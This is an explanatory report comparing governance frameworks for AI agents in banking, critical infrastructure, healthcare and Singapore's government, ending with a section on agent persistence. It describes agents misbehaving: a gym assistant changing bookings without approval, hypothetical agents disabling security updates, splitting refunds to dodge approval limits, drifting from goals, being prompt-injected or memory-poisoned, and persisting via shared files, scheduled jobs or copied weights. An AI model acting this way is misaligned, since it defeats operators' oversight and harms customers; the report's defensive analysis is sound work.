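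Suppose a card network shortens the time a bank has to resolve a dispute from 60 days to 30. Under GV-1.1, the bank could plausibly only record the new deadline in a register of legal requirements. GV-1.1.1 also requires a change in operations, so the bank would have to update the refund agent's instructions and any deadline built into the harness, then check that disputes close on time. Its evidence might include the dated change to the harness, test results for cases close to the deadline, and a monthly count of disputes still open after day 30.

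According to KPMG, the reference guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective. That makes 1,150 controls and 920 examples. They are only illustrations, and KPMG warns against treating them as a guarantee of satisfying regulators. Lowenstein Sandler expects examiners to ask which system enforces a control and what shows that it works, and thinks a bank will be in a weaker position if it answers from a policy binder instead of a system log. By that standard, the count of late disputes would be better evidence than the register of laws, because it could show that the agent was still using the old deadline.

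### Coverage of agents and drift

The matrix has 81 objectives under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. If CRI kept all of NIST's subcategories, Govern averages 4.3 objectives per subcategory, compared with 2.6 for Map and 2.7 for Measure. CRI therefore added the most detail on policies and responsibilities, and less on describing and testing systems. These counts don't measure the quality of the objectives.

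Lowenstein Sandler lists drift detection among the matrix's objectives for a model's life cycle, along with bias testing and independent validation. An agent's behaviour would also clearly fit in the matrix under NIST's Measure 2.4, which covers monitoring in production. The explanatory text in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.4*, a third-party copy, describes drift as a system ceasing to meet "the assumptions and limitations of the original design". That wording is broad enough to include an agent that starts using its tools differently.

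Coverage of agents specifically seems thin. Lowenstein Sandler mentions controls on nonhuman identities, the accounts that software uses to log in. The refund agent would have one, but so does an ordinary program that sends out monthly statements. Braswell summarises ten objectives, on subjects such as legal compliance, suppliers and privacy, and none is specific to agents. The most relevant to a rented model is probably Manage 3.1.5, on monitoring the AI risks of third-party resources, including contracts. None of the objectives that these law firms or KPMG describe deals with an agent's memory, its sub-agents or its conduct over a long trajectory, so a bank would have to interpret objectives written for AI generally to cover those subjects.

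CRI's comments to the FSB also suggest that the sector hasn't settled how to treat agents. Its "emerging considerations" include the idea of agents as "synthetic employees" and the question of who is responsible when an agent exceeds its intended scope. CRI also warns that agents at different institutions may interact in ways that no single institution's oversight would capture. For instance, a merchant's agent that files disputes and a bank's agent that settles them could fall into a pattern that neither company had tested.

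### Adoption stages

A bank starts with the questionnaire, which has statements on six subjects:

- business impact
- governance
- the way the organisation deploys AI
- its use of other companies' AI
- its goals
- how sensitive and critical its data are

The answers put the bank at the Initial, Minimal, Evolving or Embedded stage. The number of objectives that apply ranges from 21 at the Initial stage to all 230 at the Embedded stage.

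The refund agent is hard to assign to a stage. It doesn't fit Minimal, where AI neither faces outsiders nor handles sensitive data. The bank could argue for Evolving because it builds no models of its own and refunds may not count as critical business decisions. It could also argue for Embedded, which includes autonomous decisions with sensitive data. But Embedded also describes AI working at full scale across the whole organisation, and this bank has one agent in its card business.

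The framework assigns a stage to the whole organisation, although much of the risk depends on the individual agent. A small bank whose only AI system pays refunds to customers could therefore have fewer objectives to meet than a large bank with hundreds of harmless tools for summarising meetings. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* advises organisations to lean towards the later stage, because the assessment is subjective and a low result can remove controls they need. Because the framework is voluntary, the small bank could instead apply the later objectives to the refund agent and keep the earlier stage for any other systems it adopts, which would be cheaper.

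### Model risk management

Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or harms customers because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. A typical example is a model that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default, based on income, debts and payment history. The bank manages the risk in four steps:

1. It enters the model in an inventory with its purpose, owner, inputs and version.
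2. People who didn't build the model validate it. They examine its theory and data, and compare its estimates with what happened. If the model gave a group of borrowers a 2% chance of default and 5% of them defaulted, the validators would want to know why.
3. The bank continues to monitor the model's accuracy and checks whether new applicants still resemble the people in its data.
4. When the bank makes a material change, such as adding an input, the validators repeat the checks that the change affects.

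RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor's blog, argues that the 2011 guidance rests on three assumptions that do not hold for agents: that a model produces an estimate rather than an action, that it stays fairly constant between reviews, and that a validator can reconstruct how it reached an output. The blog quotes an analysis from GARP, a professional association of risk managers, which warns that "material changes in behavior can occur without a formal redevelopment event".

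Such a change could be expensive if reviews are infrequent. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 requests a month, and its rate of wrong payments rises from one in 200 to one in 100 just after the annual validation. At $60 each, the 50 extra errors a month would cost $3,000, or $36,000 before the next validation.

This criticism is a little unfair to model risk management, which includes monitoring between validations. The harder problem is knowing what to monitor. A bank eventually learns whether its default estimate for a loan was any good. But if an agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer gives up, the error may leave no trace, so the agent's record could look better than it should. Banks have a similar problem in lending, because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Comparing estimates with outcomes would also miss any customer data that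 the agent leaked while processing a correct refund.

The agent's decisions are also hard to explain. CRI told the FSB that institutions may be unable to show exactly how an advanced model arrived at an output. It recommended relying on testing, monitoring and documentation, with compensating controls such as checks on inputs and outputs, staged deployment and strict limits. For the refund agent, this would mean that validators spend less effort finding out why the model accepted a customer's claim and more confirming that the payment system rejects any refund above $200 that an employee hasn't approved. This is a reasonable way to limit the bank's losses, but it does less to help a customer find out why the agent turned her down.

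### The language model, the agent or the workflow

Before it can validate anything, the bank must decide which part of the arrangement is the "model".

The language model is the most natural candidate for validation because of its name. The bank probably uses it in several products, so validating it once would save work. But the language model on its own has no ledger, memory or payout limit. It could pass every test and still handle refunds badly if the harness gave it an outdated policy.

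If the bank validates the agent, it also tests the harness, the tools and the stored notes, so the system it tests is much closer to the one customers use. Even this scope can be too narrow, because the agent's payments may depend on a fraud score from another department or on how carefully employees read the requests they receive.

The whole workflow includes those people and systems, but it is so large that something in it changes almost every week, and the bank can't repeat a full validation each time.

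Consultants and vendors disagree on how far banks must depart from their existing methods. IBM's *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions* would keep agents within model risk management, with the usual tiers, validation, monitoring and change control. Guidehouse, a consultancy, considers agents a different control problem and wants banks to classify them by what they can do instead of how they are built. Carter and Ellison (2026), in *AI and Open Source in Financial Services*, go further and call traditional risk frameworks "structurally unequipped" for the speed of agent deployments. Ellison works for FINOS, an industry foundation that publishes its own framework.

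The IBM and Guidehouse proposals are more similar in practice than they sound. IBM also says that reviews before launch miss delegation, tool use and compounding errors, while Guidehouse would extend the existing model inventory. Both would have a bank keep one list of its systems and continue checking agents after approval.

### The 2026 guidance excludes agents

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates" (OCC, 2026). The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider such models "novel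 and rapidly evolving".

Under these definitions, the guidance would cover only part of the refund workflow. It excludes a fixed rule that refunds exact duplicate charges, because the rule involves no statistical theory. It covers a conventional statistical model that scores each request for fraud, but not the agent that reads the score, weighs the customer's explanation and pays the refund. A bank that followed only the letter of the guidance could therefore validate the fraud model thoroughly without ever validating the agent that acts on its score.

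In the rest of the footnote, quoted in *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI, the agencies say that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for whatever the guidance doesn't cover. An opinion article in American Banker concludes that the exclusion is no reprieve and that other rules on what banks do with AI outputs still apply. Another objects that bankers must now sort out agentic AI by themselves. Both are right, since banks remain responsible but get little help in deciding how much validation is enough. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future".

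Even the models that the guidance does cover face lighter supervision than before. The OCC says that failure to follow the guidance won't lead to supervisory criticism, and the agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick traces the change to complaints that examiners and banks had applied the old guidance too prescriptively, especially at community banks. The three traditional components of validation remain, but banks have more freedom to decide how independent their validators should be, according to Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*. The agencies also strengthened their expectations for models from outside suppliers. Those provisions would have suited the refund agent, since the bank rents its language model, but they don't cover it because the guidance excludes generative AI.

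This makes it less certain that examiners will enforce the Treasury's 230 objectives as strictly as Lowenstein Sandler predicts. The firm itself says federal oversight may be less aggressive, and expects state regulators to look to the framework for emerging best practice.

### Industry and international guidance

FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, has more to offer on agents specifically. Its AI Governance Framework is a free catalogue of risks and mitigations, and version 2.0 added a section on agents that FINOS says covers memory poisoning and persistent agent compromise, among other threats. The catalogue reached version 3 in October 2026. The agent risks in FINOS's *Table 2* include:

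- bypassing the authorisation for an action
- attacks through an agent's chain of tools
- poisoning of the state that an agent keeps
- misplaced trust between agents
- discovery and collection of credentials

For example, a customer's false note about a merchant, stored in the refund agent's memory, would be classed as poisoned state. CRI's matrix is more useful for assigning owners and collecting evidence, so a bank could reasonably use the two together.

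FINOS links these risks to a supervisory toolkit from IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators. The toolkit contains assessment tables for the use of AI in capital markets (FINOS's *Regulatory References*), and FINOS places the agent risks under the table on "advanced AI systems". The links are FINOS's interpretation, so they don't show that a supervisor would ask about each risk. The toolkit is also for capital markets, which don't include card refunds.

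The FSB's consultation report on sound practices for AI is broader. CRI says it covers agents that tamper with data or carry out tasks without authorisation, and includes a practice on human oversight. The US model guidance, by contrast, postpones the subject. But the FSB's practices don't replace local law, and CRI warns that institutions working across borders may find them hard to reconcile with national regimes that sort AI risks into different tiers. CRI also names the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority among the bodies with their own AI guidance. KPMG lists Singapore's guidelines on AI risk management for financial institutions among the references for the US framework, so the two should overlap to some extent.

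### The refund agent in a model inventory

The bank can avoid much of the argument over definitions by approving the workflow as a whole and listing the agent, the language model, the tools and the fraud score as its components. CRI made a similar suggestion, which it calls an AI bill of materials, to the FSB. If the developer announced a fault in one version of its model, the bank could use these lists to find every workflow that used that version.

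Guidehouse would rank the entry by the scope of the agent's actions, its access to systems and whether staff can reverse what it does. Staff may be able to take back a mistaken credit from the refund agent, but they can't recall an email that contains another customer's card history. The bank might therefore put the agent's email function in a higher tier than its payments, even though payments seem more serious.

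The inventory should also say which changes require new tests. For the refund agent, the entries might be:

| Change | Smallest part affected | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the rented model | Language model | The full set of approval tests |
| The bank edits the agent's instructions | Agent | Cases that the edit concerns and a sample of others |
| The bank adds a web browser | Agent | Permissions, hostile web pages and whole trajectories |
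| The agent's stored notes build up | Agent | Past cases, once with the notes and once without |
| Another department replaces the fraud score | Workflow | Requests near the score at which the agent refuses |
| Employees begin to approve nearly everything | Workflow | The approval point, using requests that staff should reject |

The bank will make some of these changes itself and can test them first, but others may happen without its knowledge. FINOS (2026) warns that developers may alter a model, its hidden instructions or its default settings without telling the firms that use it. A bank can ask to stay on a fixed version, which FINOS calls version pinning, but the model's answers can still vary from one run to the next. The documents the agent consults may also change, and the bank's customers may phrase requests in new ways. The bank therefore needs to repeat its tests on a schedule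 as well as after known changes.

Memory makes a material change especially hard to define. If the refund agent saves a note after every tenth case, it changes 1,000 times a month, and no bank could revalidate it each time. The bank could let the agent store routine facts, such as a hotel's billing address, and require an employee's approval for any note that affects who gets a refund. An employee would then read the note about a merchant's supposed refund policy before the agent applied it to another customer.

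## Frameworks for healthcare, critical infrastructure and government

The Treasury's framework for banks emphasises control objectives and evidence because examiners ask banks for both. Frameworks in other sectors address different problems. Water and electricity companies have to guard against intruders who take over an agent and use its access, so the main guidance for critical infrastructure covers permissions at length. Hospitals have to protect patients and their records, so healthcare frameworks concentrate on who is accountable for each agent and what happens when a medical product changes after approval. Singapore's government technology agency needed a way for one central team to review many different kinds of agents.

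### The five-country guidance for critical infrastructure

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The US National Security Agency announced it on 30 April, according to Edwards's *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (2026). The agencies wrote it as non-binding advice for government, critical infrastructure and industry.

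The strictest advice, given in the introduction, is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They should also ask whether they need an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

The agencies sort the risks into five classes and illustrate each with a hypothetical case:

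- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs. A company gives a procurement agent access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool inherits all of that access and can approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took each action.
- Design and configuration risks come from the way an organisation sets up the system. A customer support agent checks its permissions once, at start-up, and then reuses the answer. An attacker who controls a scheduling component from another supplier can then use account functions that should require a fresh check, and can move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.
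- Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts in ways its developers didn't expect, or when someone manipulates it. An agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. A small coordination fault makes several agents hand tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources, and some of them then accept false outputs from others.
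- Accountability risks arise when nobody can tell what caused an action. If several agents share the work of approving a payment and each keeps a separate log, investigators may not find the one that made the mistake.

The classes overlap, but they need different fixes. Giving the procurement agent fewer permissions would limit the damage it could do, while the support agent needs a permission check at every request. Neither fix would help much in the structural case, where each agent may stay within its permissions. For that case, the agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for identifying how accidents can arise from interactions between parts of a system as well as from faulty parts.

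An incident in August 2026 gives some support to the behaviour class. An AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the Australian agency linked the incident to the guidance's warning about agents that take shortcuts. The harm was small, but a similar shortcut in a water company's pump schedule could be much more serious.

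### Practices by phase

Most of the guidance consists of recommended practices for four phases of an agent's life. The table gives a selection.

| Phase | Mainly for | Examples of recommended practices |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | A separate cryptographic identity for each agent; points where people can interrupt, approve or reverse its work; overlapping layers of security |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Tests for loopholes in simulated environments; evaluation at several autonomy levels; a way to return to an earlier version |
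| Deployment | Vendors and deployers | Threat modelling; gradual increases in access and autonomy; a default of stopping and asking a person when uncertain; no write access to logs |
| Operation | Vendors and deployers | Monitoring of tool calls, memory and internal steps; human approval for high-impact actions; a permission check for each request |

The agencies advise organisations to manage all this within their existing cyber security programmes. That is sensible for a water company, which probably already has staff who control access to its systems. However, it could leave behaviour risks with a security team that knows how to look for intruders but not how to judge an agent's maintenance plan.

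The advice to deploy in increments is the easiest to apply. Suppose a water company wants an agent to plan pump maintenance. At first the agent only reads sensor records and drafts a weekly plan, which an engineer compares with her own. If the drafts prove reliable, the company lets the agent file work orders for backup pumps, and later for all pumps. It never gives the agent access to the controls that start and stop the pumps. If the agent misses an overdue inspection, the company can return it to drafting plans only.

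Reducing an agent's autonomy when necessary is as important as expanding it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using continuous evaluation both to expand an agent's scope and to reduce its autonomy after failures. A company that can only leave an agent running or switch it off may tolerate considerable drift before switching it off.

The guidance doesn't specify how much evidence should justify each increase in autonomy. In a July follow-up, the Australian agency advised increasing autonomy only as "confidence and assurance measures mature", according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. A manager under time pressure could decide that two weeks of good performance were enough. Better tests would help, but the agencies acknowledge that existing evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly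 reflect real conditions.

The guidance is more specific about drift than NIST's 2023 text. It recommends comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before the agent acts, to check for goal drift, in which an agent comes to pursue something other than its assigned goal. It also recommends behavioural baselines that can trigger an alert or a pause. The water company would need both, because its agent could postpone more and more inspections while keeping the written objective "maintain all pumps at the lowest cost", and a comparison of objectives would show no change.

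The limit to low-risk tasks is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. The agencies note that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities", and recommend that several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions. Perhaps they expect some organisations to ignore the limit. A literal reading of the limit would rule out the refund agent, because card histories are sensitive.

### Agent sprawl in healthcare

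A hospital's radiology department might buy an agent to sort urgent scans, while the billing office buys another to check insurance. If the employee who set up the billing agent leaves, it may keep running with access to patient records and nobody in charge of it. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, call this unmanaged growth "agent sprawl". They propose a framework with five layers, Unified Agent Lifecycle Management (UALM):

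1. A registry lists every agent, its owner, its identity and its clinical scope of practice.
2. An orchestration layer settles conflicts between agents. For example, a discharge-planning agent can't override a medication-safety agent while a clinical risk remains unresolved.
3. A context and memory layer limits which patient information an agent can retrieve and how long it keeps it.
4. A guardrail layer checks each action against a written policy and can block it or stop the agent, for instance if it tries to change a drug without human oversight.
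5. A lifecycle layer covers launch, changes and retirement. Every agent has an expiry date, and the system revokes its credentials when it retires.

The registry and the expiry date are the main ways to limit sprawl. The registry lets a hospital see that it already has a scheduling agent before a second department buys one. An agent with an expiry date stops unless somebody renews it, so one without an owner should eventually shut down. The hospital would still need plenty of warning before each date, since an agent that monitors patients for sepsis shouldn't stop because somebody missed a renewal form.

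Prakash and colleagues also set numerical targets, which NIST avoids. To reach the second of four maturity levels, a hospital must meet seven targets, including having named owners for at least 80% of its agents, revoking credentials within a median of 14 days, and keeping its "control drift rate" at or below 15%. The control drift rate is the share of agents operating outside their approved policy, model, prompt or configuration. This is narrower than behavioural drift, because an agent that gradually stopped checking for allergies could still count as within its baseline if its settings stayed the same. The paper states that the 15% limit is an assumption.

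The paper evaluates the framework by simulating three imaginary hospitals, and no real hospital has tested it. The simulated hospitals have 150, 400 and 800 beds and start with 4, 10 and 22 agents respectively. In each of six months, every agent can fail in several ways, with base rates such as 8% for drift and 5% for losing its owner. The simulation ran 1,000 times for each hospital under each of four conditions: no governance, a registry alone, a simplified version of the NIST framework, and UALM.

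In the modelled medium-sized hospital, 14.6% of agents were outside their approved settings after six months under UALM, compared with 27.3% under the simplified NIST framework. There were 0.12 incidents per agent per month under UALM and 0.24 under the NIST version. These results are weak evidence about real hospitals because they depend largely on the model's assumptions. UALM was assigned a 78–92% chance of detecting a failure when fully in place, and the NIST version a 25–50% chance, so UALM was almost certain to perform better. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that the results are projections and that nobody has calibrated the rates against real agents.

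The simulation is more useful for showing what the framework would depend on. When adoption stalled halfway, the medium-sized hospital had 0.186 incidents per agent per month, against 0.111 under normal adoption. The paper says that stalling erased about 80% of the benefit, but its own figures suggest a smaller loss. If normal adoption cuts incidents by 60% to reach 0.111, the rate without governance is about 0.28. At 0.186, the hospital would still prevent a third of incidents and lose a little under half of the benefit. Central control also adds risk, because incident rates rose about 2.8 times during simulated outages of the control system. Even with full UALM, only about a fifth of runs reached the second maturity level.

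### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and a manufacturer normally needs a new review before it makes a significant change to a device. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a stated range of changes in advance. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, how it will test them, and how they could affect the device's risks and benefits. It can then make changes within the plan without a new submission. A consultant quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) described the idea as test-driven development with "your tests pre-approved". The first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical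 Devices* (2026).

For software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, a plan might let the manufacturer retrain the software on images from new scanners. The manufacturer could release the update if it still found at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raised no more false alarms than before. A version that also looked for tumours would fall outside the plan and need its own review.

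Such a plan specifies the behaviour to compare a system with and how far the system may depart from it, both of which NIST's text leaves open. The plan also stops small losses from adding up. Suppose the manufacturer compared each update only with the previous version and accepted a loss of one percentage point. Ten updates could take the software from 95% to 85% without failing a test. A fixed minimum of 95% would block the first loss.

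The plans work less well for agents because an agent's behaviour can change without an update. Under the existing quality rules, a design change after release triggers new verification. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that products built on generative AI may change continuously, or their performance may drift, "even without discrete modifications". If new clinical notes or stored memories altered a hospital agent's behaviour, the manufacturer would have no design change to compare with its plan.

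As with the refund agent, the developer of a rented model may also change it in a way that the manufacturer's plan does not cover. A hospital could cause a similar problem by connecting the agent to a new records system.

A fixed set of brain scans is a reasonable test for software with one narrow task, but an agent can receive almost any request and respond with a long series of actions. The FDA says that for generative AI "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for traditional testing, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI-enabled devices*. A plan for an agent could set a minimum score on a test set, but passing would be weaker evidence of safety than it is for the narrow software.

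### The FDA's 2026 questions about agents

The FDA raised several of these problems in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. On the paper's web page, the FDA says it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose any change of policy. Comments were due by 19 October.

Covington reports that the FDA doesn't propose a separate framework for agents and notes that some agents may not count as medical devices. A hospital's appointment-booking agent, for example, might not. For agents that are medical devices, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asks whether multi-step action, use of external tools and fewer opportunities for human review call for additional evaluation or oversight.

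Innolitics describes possible tests of whether an agent plans within safe limits, notices when a tool returns an error, and waits for a person before any irreversible action. The results before approval would serve as a baseline, and the manufacturer would retest the same abilities after modifying the device, possibly under a change control plan. The FDA also asks how to handle changes that a model's developer makes without the manufacturer's involvement.

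The proposal most relevant to drift is to test devices periodically after release, have independent clinicians review samples of their work, and monitor for worse performance. Periodic tests don't depend on anyone noticing a change, so they would cover the main gap in the plans. The FDA is considering whether this monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before approval.

Innolitics supports that trade because a study before approval covers only one version of a device at one time, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm sells regulatory services to device manufacturers, who would save money under the proposal. It is right that monitoring can catch these failures, but they may already have reached patients by then. The trade therefore seems easier to defend for an agent that drafts messages for a nurse to check than for one that starts treatment on its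 own. Lenz adds that the FDA has accepted similar trades in principle but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

Formal policy could take years. According to Covington, the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

### GovTech's capability framework for government

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, published its Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework with a researcher from the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) argue in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* that in-depth, customised assessments of every agent aren't sustainable. They wanted a method that a central governance team could apply to very different systems without treating them all as equally dangerous.

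The framework covers risks from three sources: an agent's components, the system's design and its capabilities. The components are the model, tools, instructions and memory. The design includes how several agents fit together, what each may access and how people monitor them. Capabilities are the actions the system can take on its own. The framework lists 13, such as running code, making payments and sending official communications to courts or regulators without human oversight.

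Basing rules on an agent's capabilities instead of its individual tools is unusual. Several search tools may give an agent the same capability, while one code-management tool may give it many. Rules for each tool would soon be out of date, but a rule for "internet and search access" covers whichever search engine the agent uses. This is close to the action-space idea in IMDA's framework, with a list of risks and controls for each type of action.

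One of the paper's examples is a hypothetical agent that researches a question on the web and writes a report. Its internet access goes through the following steps:

1. The team records the capability and considers how it could fail. The framework offers three possibilities: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions.
2. Here the concern is manipulation, so the team enters a risk in its register: malicious websites could expose the agent to prompt injection.
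3. It scores the risk from 1 to 5. Impact gets a 4 because the harm could spread beyond the agent and damage the company's reputation. Likelihood gets a 5 because real attacks have worked and the attacker needs no access to the system.
4. The company requires controls for risks that score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so this one qualifies.
5. The recommended controls are a filter that looks for attacks in incoming text, a step that neutralises special characters in web content before it reaches the model, and a structured search service in place of copying whole web pages.
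6. The team assesses the residual risk. A filter trained on old attacks, for example, may miss a new one.

The full register lists 38 possible risks for this agent. Ten pass the company's thresholds, which lead to 17 controls. A second hypothetical agent, which builds web applications and can run code and manage files, has 48 possible risks, of which 25 need controls. Part of the difference comes from the second company's lower threshold for likelihood, so the counts are not directly comparable.

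The thresholds are also the weakest part of the method. In the examples, a risk appears to need a specific control only if it passes both. With the research company's settings, a catastrophic risk with an impact of 5 but a likelihood of 3 would not need one. That would be a poor result for a government AI agent with access to every citizen's benefit records. An agency could fix this by requiring controls for every risk with the highest impact score. Khoo and colleagues also suggest including only risks that research or industry cases support, which keeps the register short but may leave out failures that nobody has seen yet.

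The framework makes some changes easy to classify. Replacing one search engine with another leaves an agent's capabilities the same, while letting the agent make payments means the team must consider a new set of risks. Gradual drift is harder to classify because an agent may begin to use an existing capability differently. For example, the research agent could come to rely on less trustworthy websites while its declared capabilities remained correct, and the governance team's regular reviews of the register wouldn't necessarily reveal the change. Khoo and colleagues leave tests of the risks and controls to future work, so the worked examples show how to apply the method but not whether it prevents harm.

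### Comparison across sectors

| Framework | Who must follow it | What the organisation assesses | What prompts reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: Treasury framework | Nobody, though examiners may refer to it | The organisation's stage of AI adoption and up to 230 control objectives | A new adoption stage; for individual systems, the bank's own rules on changes and reviews |
| Critical infrastructure: five-country guidance | Nobody | An agent's access, tasks, behaviour and connections | Failures, anomalies, new threats and continuous evaluation |
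| Healthcare: UALM | Nobody | Each agent's owner, permissions and approved settings | Expiry, a change of scope or a departure from the settings |
| Healthcare: FDA change control plans | Manufacturers with an authorised plan | The device and its planned changes | A change outside the plan |
| Government: ARC Framework | Teams in organisations that adopt it | Components, design and capabilities | New capabilities and regular reviews of the register |

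Only the FDA's plans have legal force, and they fit agents poorly. Most organisations that deploy agents can therefore use whatever they find useful in any sector's frameworks.

Expiry dates on credentials would be among the easiest measures for other sectors to adopt. A bank could let a refund agent's credentials lapse every six months unless the agent's owner renews them. Permission checks at each request should also transfer easily, because an outdated permission is dangerous in any sector.

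Change control plans would take more work but could save time later. The bank's validators could agree in advance that staff may edit the refund agent's instructions if the agent still makes no more than three errors on 500 past cases. Giving the agent a web browser would fall outside the plan, and ARC's list of capabilities would help explain why. The bank's scheduled tests could reuse the same 500 cases, which would avoid the gap in the FDA's plans.

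The restriction to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would be much harder to apply in banking or medicine, where it would exclude many of the uses that organisations most want from agents.

The other sectors, in turn, could adopt finance's practice of requiring evidence. Under the five-country guidance, the water company should check for goal drift, but the guidance doesn't explain how to prove that it did. A control objective could require the company to produce the approved objective, the date of the last comparison and a record of what staff did about any difference.

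## What persistence means and how frameworks limit it

Expiry dates and fresh permission checks limit what an agent can carry over from one task to the next. This carrying over is often called persistence, but the word has several meanings. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, states that "autonomy and persistence increase the attack surface", which could refer to an agent's memory, its running time or both. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), persistence is a model's tendency to keep trying when it meets an obstacle. The October guide by NIST, NSA and CISA uses the word for ways code can relaunch or regain access. The distinction matters because the controls differ. For example, giving the refund agent a new password won't correct a false note it has stored.

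### Four kinds of persistence

What persists can be an agent's state, operation, access or effort:

- **Persistent state** is information from one session that can affect a later one, whether it sits in the agent's memory or in ordinary files. The refund agent's note that a hotel chain often bills twice is an example.
- **Persistent operation** means that the agent keeps running, or starts again, without a new request from a person. The bank might have it recheck open disputes every night.
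- **Persistent access** is access that still works after the task that justified it. It may take the form of a password, a right that a customer delegated to the agent, or a sub-agent with its own permissions.
- **Persistent effort** means that the agent continues to pursue a goal past an obstacle or an instruction to stop.

Effort is the hardest of these to judge. If the ledger search times out, the agent should probably try again. But if the payment system rejects a $300 refund because no employee has approved it, the agent shouldn't split it into two $150 payments. The bank can help the agent tell its decisions from faults like the time-out by having the payment system return "needs approval" instead of "failed".

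In computer security, persistence means a foothold that survives attempts to remove an intruder, such as a restart or a password change. The October guide advises organisations to map and restrict persistence mechanisms. National Law Review gives the examples of malicious code that relaunches, which corresponds to persistent operation, and hidden code that reopens access later, which corresponds to persistent access. A false note that survives a clean-up of the agent's memory can also be a foothold, so the security sense overlaps with persistent state too. It doesn't overlap with effort, because a foothold can lie unused for months.

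The guide flags two particular concerns, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and running a model without monitoring. Either could let an agent keep running after its operator shut down the original. A bank that rents its model normally has no access to the weights, so copying them is mainly a concern for developers.

### Three difficult cases

If the bank erases the refund agent's memory but the agent has saved notes in a shared folder, its state persists as long as it can still read the folder, even if the bank doesn't count the folder as "memory". *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some agents passed goals on through shared files when researchers disabled their dedicated memory. If the bank blocks the refund agent from the folder, the notes can still affect any other agent that reads them.

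Next, suppose the bank moves the agent to a new model but keeps the old memory. The agent's state persists, and so does its access if the bank leaves its credentials unchanged. The survey warns that an agent can store goals for a later agent to pursue, even one that runs on a different model. The bank might still list the system as the same agent, but nobody has approved this combination of model and memory. The bank should therefore test the new model with the old memory as well as with an empty one.

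The bank should also review the agent's permissions, because a more capable model may be able to do more with them. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, uses the term "identity drift" for cases where an agent's capabilities change while its level of authorisation stays the same.

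Finally, suppose the bank stops the agent, but a job the agent scheduled still emails customers every night. The operation persists even if the job is a fixed script that never calls the model. Access persists too, since the job needs permission to use the email system. Revoking that permission would stop the emails but leave the job in place, so they would resume if someone restored access. A complete shutdown therefore has to cover scheduled jobs as well as the agent.

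### Why running for longer raises the risk

An agent that runs for longer has more opportunities to do something wrong, even if its behaviour never gets worse. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking an unauthorised action on each independent task, the chance of at least one such action is about 10% in a test of 100 tasks and 95% in 3,000 live tasks, which the refund agent would complete in nine days.

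A clean test is therefore weak evidence about a long deployment. An agent that takes unauthorised actions 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests without one (0.97^100), so 100 clean results can't rule out rates of up to about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At a 3% rate, the refund agent would take about 300 unauthorised actions a month.

These calculations assume that the result of one task doesn't change the odds in the next. Memory breaks this assumption, as the formal set-up in *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, makes clear. The memory after session *t* is

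*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ),

where *τ*ₜ is the record of the session and *U* is whatever the system does to update its memory. Before the session, the agent retrieves

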